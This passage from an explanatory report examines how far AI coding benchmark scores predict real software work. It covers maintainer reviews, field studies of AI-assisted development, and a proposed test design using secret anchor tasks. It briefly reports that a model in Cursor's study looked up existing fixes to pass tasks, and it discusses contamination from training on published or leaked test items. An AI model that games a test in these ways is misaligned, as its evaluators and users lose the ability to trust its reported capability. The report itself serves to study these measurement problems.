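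Forecasters also need to know whether the gap is growing, and the evidence that it is growing is very weak. Acceptance rates rose more slowly than benchmark scores, by 9.6 points a year (standard error 5.5). Among models that were the best available when they came out, the difference was 4.1 points a year (standard error 12.1).

The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review, so METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The models of late 2026 may do much better, so the finding that maintainers would reject about half should not be applied to them without a new study.

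### From more code to more finished software

Acceptable code still has to become software that people use, and two field studies from 2026 measured that process. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief set a target in June 2025 for engineers to use AI to double, within a year, the number of pull requests (proposed changes to a program) they merged each month. The study used records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. It compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, adjusting for changes in the output of colleagues whose AI use stayed the same during those months.

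Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with further use. The company nearly doubled its output in the tenth month. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase. The added pull requests were larger, so developers were not just splitting their work into smaller pieces. However, each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that developers later undid stayed flat.

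Measures of real work can be gamed too, and this company had announced its measure as a target. The rate of undone changes stayed flat, which suggests that quality held up, but an overloaded reviewer's approval is weaker evidence of good code than approval used to be. The developers also chose when to start using AI, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. The study also can't show whether better benchmark scores led to more output. Three major models came out during the period, but the company's records don't show which model a developer used, so He and colleagues could not separate the models' effects.

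Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. Among developers who used all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, saved changes rose by 180%, the number of projects they worked on by 50%, and software releases by only 30%. More new apps appeared in four large app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise.

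The researchers think that human work is the bottleneck. They estimate that AI output is a poor substitute for the human effort of reviewing and releasing code, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. If AI output and human effort both start at 1 and count equally, which is a simplification, that elasticity gives

output = (½ × AI^(−3) + ½ × human^(−3))^(−1/3)

Doubling the AI part raises output by 21%. Multiplying it by ten raises output by 26%, which is close to the maximum AI could add while human effort stays the same.

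A modest rise in releases therefore doesn't prove that coding benchmarks are wrong, because a model might write code as well as its score suggests while the firm releases little more software because its reviewers are busy. METR's reviews check the benchmark more directly, while the field studies show what else we need to know to predict economic effects. Demirer and colleagues also studied mostly public projects, and the results may differ for software that companies build for themselves.

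### Why benchmarks can still inform

On a podcast from Epoch AI, Greg Burnham argued that much of the disappointment with benchmarks comes from expecting too much of them. Unless the system cheated, a high score shows that it can do tasks like those in the test. His example is GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of office tasks that come with all the documents needed. A system that does well on it can take over such self-contained tasks, but people shouldn't expect it to replace an office worker.

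His colleague Tom Adamczewski is less confident. He said that in 2020 he would have expected far larger economic effects from systems that could answer half the questions in GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions that are hard to answer even with a web search. He suspects that long, complicated jobs are inherently hard to turn into a benchmark, so high scores on better benchmarks may also come with smaller economic effects than expected. Both still think benchmarks are worth making, and they disagree mostly about how far a result extends beyond the tasks tested.

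Adamczewski's own benchmark, MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with METR, is designed to have adjustable difficulty. The AI system receives an existing program's documentation and a working copy that it can run but whose code it can't read. It has to write a new program that behaves exactly like the original. The simplest programs have as few as ten lines of code, and the largest the team had prepared had about 100,000. In principle, the same set-up could extend to the Linux kernel, which has tens of millions of lines.

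By the time of the podcast, the best systems could do nearly everything except the hardest tasks. The most difficult task they had definitely completed was a text converter whose original has about 16,000 lines. Adamczewski guessed that an experienced engineer would need several weeks to do it without AI, but called this extremely speculative.

This set-up lets testers move on to harder tasks without changing the kind of work, which should make a link between old and new tasks easier to defend. But a program's length is only a rough guide to difficulty, since a long program may be repetitive. Models may also have trained on the code of some of the original programs. A system tested on MirrorCode always knows exactly what the program must do, while much real work consists of finding that out.

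### A test that combines the methods

A tester could combine secret anchors, new tasks and outside review so that each makes up for weaknesses in the others. Suppose a tester runs 200 programming tasks every six months, of which 50 are secret anchors from earlier rounds and 150 are new. The tester runs 25 to 30 earlier systems in every round alongside the latest ones, with the same harness and budget. After each round, the tester publishes the new tasks, except for ten that replace the ten oldest anchors.

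| Rule | What it guards against | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Write 150 new tasks each round | Memorised answers | Writing and checking 300 tasks a year |
| Reuse 50 secret anchors | Unnoticed changes in grading or difficulty | A risk of leaks whenever a company's servers receive them |
| Publish the new tasks afterwards | Faults that outsiders could not otherwise find | Free practice material for developers |
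| Retest 25 to 30 earlier systems | Mistaking an easier round for progress | Up to 6,000 extra attempts |
| Use one harness and budget | Mistaking better software for a better model | A harness that may suit some models badly |
| Drop anchors that shift | Leaked or outdated tasks that distort the link | The loss of some sound anchors |
| Replace ten anchors a round | Slow leaks and tasks that become too easy | No shared tasks between rounds three years apart |

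Retesting is likely to be the largest expense. The agent in the App Store test spent $25 on building and submitting its app. At that rate, 6,000 attempts would cost $150,000. At $300 each, the limit for one Erdős problem, they would cost $1.8 million.

Running the earlier systems on the anchors also helps distinguish a leak from a change in the test. A stored copy of an open-weight model can't have learned the anchors since the last round, so if its score on them changes by more than chance allows, the harness or the grading has probably changed. If the stored models score as before but the latest models do unexpectedly well on the anchors compared with the new tasks, the anchors have probably leaked. For a single model scoring about 50%, the difference between its scores on 50 anchors and 150 new tasks has a standard error of about eight points. A leak would therefore have to add about 16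 points to stand out, though pooling results from several models could reveal a smaller one.

Individual anchors are harder to check. If 30 systems attempt an anchor once in each round, the change in its estimated difficulty has a standard error of about 0.5 units. A tester who drops every anchor that moves by two standard errors will lose two or three of the 50 by chance each round. A threshold of three standard errors avoids this, but then an anchor that half the systems used to solve is kept until more than 80% solve it. Several attempts per system would make the check more sensitive.

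Errors in the links add up over the years. If 30 earlier systems score about 50% on the 150 new tasks in each round, each link has a standard error of about 0.04 units. After ten links, or five years, the error is about 0.13 units, slightly less than the 0.14 units of error in one system's score on 200 tasks. This assumes that the systems' errors are independent. If the 30 systems were variants of five models with the same strengths and weaknesses, the error after ten links would be about 0.33 units, so the tester should choose systems from many companies.

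Stretching is more dangerous because it compounds from one link to the next. Costa calculates that a panel of about this size would reliably detect a link that stretches the scale by 10%, but would often miss one that stretches it by 5%. Ten links that each stretched the scale by 5% would exaggerate the differences between systems by 63%. If each link instead stretched or shrank the scale at random, the total distortion would typically be about 16%. Because tasks are replaced gradually, the first and fifth rounds still share 20 tasks, which the tester can use as a partial check by comparing the two rounds directly.

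The design can't detect whether a model has been trained on the published tasks. After five years, developers would have about 1,400 of them. A model trained on those would do better on both the anchors and the new tasks, so it would appear more capable in comparisons with earlier systems. The tester could publish fewer tasks, which would reduce outside scrutiny, or occasionally test all the systems on tasks from another source.

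Outside review would show whether the scores still reflect performance on real work. Each round, maintainers could review 100 AI solutions that passed the tests, mixed with human ones, without knowing who wrote them. If they accepted half of the AI solutions in one round and 35% in a later one, the fall would be about two standard errors. That would be a warning that passing the tests had become a weaker sign of acceptable work, even if the scores were still rising.

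### Judging a published claim

Readers seldom have a test this good, but they can ask the same questions about any claim. Suppose a company announces that AI programming ability more than tripled in eight months, citing a rise in the best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro from 23.3% to 80.3%.

1. **Which tasks?** Find out what work they represent and whether anyone has audited them. OpenAI's engineers judged about a third of these programming tasks broken.
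2. **Who could see them?** The tasks are public, so any developer could have trained on them or on similar ones.
3. **What were the conditions?** Look for the harness, the budget, the number of attempts and access to the internet. Zhu and colleagues would also ask whether the score describes a model or a complete system. In Cursor's study, one leading model looked up the existing fix in most of its successes, so stricter conditions might have produced a much lower score.
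4. **What links the new score to the earlier ones?** Both scores come from the same tasks, so nobody has to convert one into the other. But a pass rate is not a unit of ability, so "tripled" describes the score and not the system.
5. **What outside evidence is there?** Look for real work, or for another group using a different method. Several reports may share one source. In Costa's record of AI progress, 52 of 71 quantitative results came from a single METR programme. METR's maintainers reviewed solutions to a different benchmark by older models, so their findings don't settle this claim.

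The best systems pass more of these tests than they did eight months earlier. Some of the gain is probably real, since METR's time horizons also grew over roughly the same period, but the pass rates can't show how much.
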